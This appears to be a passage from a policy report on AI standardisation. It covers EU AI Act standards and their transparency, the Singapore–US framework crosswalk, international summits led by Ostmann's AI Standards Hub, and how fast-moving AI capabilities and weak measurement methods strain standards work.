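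The group had already asked the Commission, which was overseeing the process, for the drafters' affiliations. Officials replied that they held no documents showing them.

In its defence, the Commission said it supervises the work closely and checks the result. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, where they explain the law but do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after the Commission approves a finished standard. The European Commission (2025) had also told the group that experts in fundamental rights were taking part "much more than for other product safety" laws.

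These checks should catch a standard that falls short of the Act, but they are less useful against one that meets the Act and favours the companies that wrote it. The Commission accepts that it may not interfere with the technical content once a draft satisfies the law, so the committee chooses between tests that would both be lawful. The comparison with other product safety laws is also undemanding, because standards for lifts or toys seldom raise questions about discrimination.

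The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 and found no maladministration in its decision of 25 November 2026 (European Ombudsman, 2026). But two days later the office published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which asked the Commission for more transparency from the organisations that write the AI standards. By then, EN 18286 had been giving companies a presumption of conformity for six weeks.

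Ostmann could accept most of the complaint, since he set up the Hub because participation was unequal. The complainants want rules on disclosure and balance, which are compatible with the information and training the Hub offers. Disclosure would also provide some of the evidence that the Hub's evaluation lacked. JTC 21 has surveyed its members about inclusiveness, but *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), cautions that the replies may not represent the 195 people eligible to answer. A published list of affiliations would give a firmer count, although it would not show who does most of the drafting.

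Neither approach pays for anyone's time. The EU scheme StandICT.eu does, by funding fellowships for experts who take part in standards work. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The legacy of StandICT.eu 2026* reports that the scheme's latest round received 961 applications and funded 342 from a budget of €2.9 million, or about €8,500 each. At that rate, what DSIT spent on the Hub's pilot would have covered well over 100 fellowships. The Hub's partners suggested a fellowship programme of their own in 2023. To correct the imbalance Ostmann described, such a programme would have to reserve places for civil society and small firms, because an open competition could easily favour people who already know how the committees work.

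## International standards and the safety of advanced AI

A company that sells a hiring tool in the UK, Canada and Singapore has to satisfy three governments about the same software. If each government wants its own tests and records, the company has to do much of the work three times or stay out of the smaller markets. Shared standards could let it do most of the work once. Ostmann has promoted international cooperation on standards since at least 2023, and the Hub has since tried to extend it to advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them.

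### The case for cooperation

In their proposal for the 2023 Internet Governance Forum workshop, Ostmann and his colleagues argued that AI standards would be widely used, and make different countries' rules compatible, only if many countries and interest groups helped develop them. Policymakers call this compatibility regulatory interoperability. Each country keeps its own rules, but work done under one country's rules counts towards meeting another's.

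At the workshop, Ostmann mostly asked questions. Wan Sie Lee of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) explained the benefit to companies. In the Digital Watch transcript, she says that firms operating internationally want to know that their work on responsible AI fits both Singaporean and American requirements. The four countries represented on the panel had taken different approaches.

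| Country | Approach | What its speaker wanted from cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The AI Standards Hub, which informs and trains people who might contribute to standards | Joint research on standards |
| Canada | A government-backed group that works out which standards particular uses of AI need | A survey of what already exists, so that no country repeats another's work |
| Singapore | Adopts other countries' work where possible and concentrates its own effort on testing tools | No fragmentation of standards and regulations |
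| Australia | A small delegation, active on the international AI committee since 2018 | Compatible rules rather than identical ones |

Australia had gone furthest in putting standards into practice. Aurelie Jacquet, who chaired its national AI standards committee, said that public services in New South Wales had to put their AI through an assurance framework that draws on standards. Ashley Casovan, from Canada, was more cautious about how much a single standard could do. She wanted separate standards for organisations, products and individual training, and said that broad discussions of "all types of AI in all types of contexts" make it hard to involve the right people. A standard for hiring tools, for example, would be of little use to a company that makes diagnostic software.

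All four countries are rich and already had people working on AI standards, so cooperation among them is a fairly easy test of the idea.

### Singapore's mapping to the American framework

In the same week as the workshop, Singapore and the United States announced a "crosswalk", a table that matches the parts of one framework to the parts of another. This puts Lee's point into practice. MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023), the Singapore government's announcement, said the crosswalk would reduce companies' compliance costs but gave no figure.

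Singapore's AI Verify is a voluntary framework that companies use to assess their own AI systems against 11 principles, such as fairness and accountability. It combines software tests with checks on how the company develops and manages the system. The American AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

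Under the first item in "govern", an organisation should have transparent and effective policies for managing AI risk. The crosswalk, NIST (2023), matches this item to 17 entries in AI Verify under nine headings, from transparency to data governance. A single check can also match more than one American item, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* gives the example of an accountability check that appears under two. A company that has documented this check for Singapore can use the same records for both.

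AI Verify was originally designed for conventional models, such as those that sort applicants into categories. A second crosswalk, NIST (2025), extended the exercise to generative AI and matched more than 200 suggested actions.

A company can use a crosswalk to see which records it can reuse and what more it has to do, but not to establish that a system is good enough. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 30% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men. AI Verify can measure the gap, and the American framework recommends comparing error rates between groups. But AI Verify sets no pass mark, so a company could complete both and still not know whether a gap of ten percentage points is acceptable.

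The frameworks also match less closely than a table suggests. The crosswalk left out AI Verify's software tests because the American framework has no equivalent. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, which lists mappings to many other frameworks, warns that a listing does not mean either document fully covers the other. Both frameworks are voluntary, so following them does not prove that a company has obeyed the law in either country.

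Linking ten national frameworks directly would take 45 crosswalks, one for each pair. If the countries instead mapped their frameworks to the same international standard, they would need only ten. This is a good argument for international standards, provided the common standard's requirements are strong enough.

According to Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit*, some AI standards refer companies to "applicable legal requirements" instead of international human rights norms. A company could then follow the same standard in two countries and protect people much less in one of them. In December 2025, the main international standards bodies partly acknowledged this problem in a statement agreed in Seoul. They committed to deepening their understanding of how standards and human rights interact (techUK, 2025), which still falls short of writing particular rights into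 a standard.

### Summits in London and Glasgow

The Hub held its first global summit in London on 17 and 18 March 2025, with the OECD, the UN human rights office and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups. The first day continued the themes of the 2023 workshop. Ostmann joined a panel on whether standards could make national rules compatible, and others discussed human rights and the regions not represented on standards committees. Speakers now included people from Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil.

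The second day was about foundation models. Its aim, according to the programme, AI Standards Hub (2025), was to find ways for the AI safety and standards communities to work together. Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities and often publish quickly, while standards writers turn established practice into requirements that a committee can accept. One panel brought together the UK's AI Security Institute, the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers of advanced AI, the benchmarking group MLCommons and the engineers' association IEEE.

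A version of this problem came up at the workshop in 2023, when an audience member complained that government policy almost never accepts standards written by the internet's technical community. Ostmann answered that connecting with such groups was part of the Hub's mission. These connections matter even more for advanced AI, because much of the relevant knowledge is in companies and safety institutes that are not standards bodies.

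Ostmann also sat on a panel on the second day with researchers from the UK, the Japanese AI Safety Institute and a Chinese government-affiliated academy. The programme indicates the Hub's priorities but does not establish his own view of the risks of advanced AI or of how far standards can reduce them. He came closer to a personal position in his 2023 evidence to the House of Lords, where he suggested a shared way for regulators to gather information about large language models.

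The second summit, in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026, focused on measurement and assurance, the testing and checking of AI systems. Ostmann took part in a panel on the limits of regulation. White (2026), in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, quoted him as saying that standards help companies comply with regulation but also complement it by "performing functions that regulation can't perform". A law can require a developer to test its model, for example, but legislators are badly placed to specify the test and keep it up to date.

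### Programmes for policymakers abroad

Early in 2026, Ostmann and Chris Thomas led AI governance programmes with the UK Foreign Office for policymakers in the Philippines and Latin America. The February sessions in Manila focused on AI bills then before both houses of the Philippine Congress, including whether institutions were ready and how the bills would fit with existing law (LSE, 2026). The Philippines had already shown an interest in the Hub's work. Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, a Philippine official who attended the London summit, called in *Driving Global AI Cooperation* (2025) for a national roadmap for AI standards aligned with regional and OECD frameworks.

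In March the team held workshops in the Mexican Senate with Mexican officials and legislators and Colombian experts. It also held workshops at the British Embassy in Brasília with participants from Brazil, Argentina and Chile. Brazil's data protection authority, which is expected to be the main AI regulator under the country's proposed law, sent representatives. Both sets of workshops included a session on AI and the future of work.

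Such help is well timed, since adopting a shared definition while drafting a law is easier than amending the law later. Ostmann said the programmes gave participants room "to learn from one another across contexts". This account comes from LSE, which ran the programmes, and LSE doesn't say whether any of the bills changed as a result.

### Standards that take years

The most serious practical objection to relying on standards for advanced AI is that they take too long to develop. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks. At that rate, it would increase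 about a thousandfold in three years, slightly less time than ISO/IEC 42001 took to develop.

The rate may not hold for three years. But even at half the rate, task length would double five times, and models would handle tasks 32 times as long by the time the standard appeared.

This problem is worst for standards with fixed thresholds. In March 2025 the best models could complete tasks of about an hour. A committee starting work then might have reserved its strictest tests for models that could complete eight-hour tasks, expecting only a few exceptional systems to qualify. By November 2026, less than two years later, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so the strictest tests would already have applied to ordinary commercial products. A fixed test can fail in a similar way, because once every new model passes it, it no longer distinguishes safe models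 from dangerous ones.

Rules about process last longer. A standard could require a developer to test each new model at the limits of its abilities, have an outside assessor check the results, and repeat the tests after any major change. These requirements would make as much sense for a model that can work for a month as for one that can work for an hour. Specialists at the Glasgow summit made the same distinction, according to *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, an account by Pratt, a member of the Partnership on AI's staff.

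A developer can comply with a process rule by running easy tests. Pratt therefore argued that process standards need trusted assessors with the authority to give their expert judgement. Process rules can also go out of date. One written for chatbots might cover only the model's replies and miss the harm an AI agent can do by deleting files or spending money. Formal ISO work on guidance for agents was still at an early planning stage in March 2026.

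### The EU's late standards

In the EU, slow work on standards has also delayed the law. Sundeep Bhandari of the National Physical Laboratory told the 2023 workshop that the European Commission had asked for standards on ten issues to support the AI Act. The programme for the March 2026 event in Glasgow described this work as entering the "finishing stretch" (AI Standards Hub, 2026). White reported that some EU organisations were complaining at the time that they could not comply effectively without the promised standards.

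The gap in standards remained in June. Preiss and Newman (2026) report in *ETSI chief eyes larger AI role as EU grapples with standards gap* that Jan Ellsberger, who heads the European standards body ETSI, warned that the EU's AI rules would succeed only if they became practical standards for building and testing products. EN 18286, which gained legal effect in October, covers only quality management, one of the ten issues.

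At METR's rate, the 16-month postponement of the Act's high-risk duties spans more than four doublings. The comparison is rough, since METR tests the most capable models and many high-risk systems are simpler. Still, the delay shows a risk in Ostmann's approach. When a law depends on standards for its detail, a late standard can leave people without the law's protection, even if nobody objects to the law.

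### What nobody can measure well yet

The other main problem is that a standard can only require a measurement that somebody knows how to make, and faster committees would not change that. Luis Aranda, an OECD economist on Ostmann's panel in Glasgow, said that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good".

Measurement institutes have long experience of making results comparable. Two laboratories can weigh the same object and get nearly the same answer because they share a unit and know how accurate their scales are. Trustworthiness has no such unit, and two laboratories could give the same chatbot different questions, or let it use different tools, and reach opposite conclusions about its reliability. Bhandari asked in 2023 how anyone would measure trustworthiness quantitatively. *Metrology as a cornerstone for trustworthy AI*, from the Dutch measurement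 institute VSL, reported that people at Glasgow were still asking how to know when an AI system is "good enough".

Agents are even harder to assess because their failures may come from a bad plan or a misused tool several steps before anything visibly goes wrong. Pratt warned that such failures may go unseen. Finding them requires monitoring after release, but the assurance firms at Glasgow said customers requested this service least. At the assurance workshop, 52% of participants named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. When asked what would raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation, the most popular answer. Some of those present sell assurance and would gain from such a law, but the result also suggests that specialists do not expect voluntary standards alone to create enough demand.

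The UK has begun to fund work on the measurement problem. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement, led by NPL, to develop scientifically sound methods of assurance. Its work could eventually give standards committees better tests to choose from.

### Standards in the UK's proposed compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026).

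Governments could agree to independent checks and mean very different things by them. One might accept an auditor chosen and paid by the developer, while another might insist on a public body with full access to the model. Standards could narrow the difference by setting out what makes a checker independent and competent, what access it needs, and what its report must contain. They could also set out how to report incidents, so that a regulator in Japan can understand a failure reported in Brazil. Most of these rules concern process, so they suit a fast-moving technology better than a list of pass marks would.

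Standards could not settle how much risk is acceptable or who may stop a company from releasing a model. Those are political decisions that need legal powers to enforce them. The UK has few such powers, since its AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. Britain could therefore ask other countries, for a time, to accept checks that its own law does not require.

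Timing is also a problem. If a committee began a new standard for the compact in January 2027 and took as long as ISO/IEC 42001 did, it would publish the standard in about May 2030. Governments that want independent checks sooner would have to start with existing frameworks and methods safety institutes already use, and let standards bodies formalise what works.
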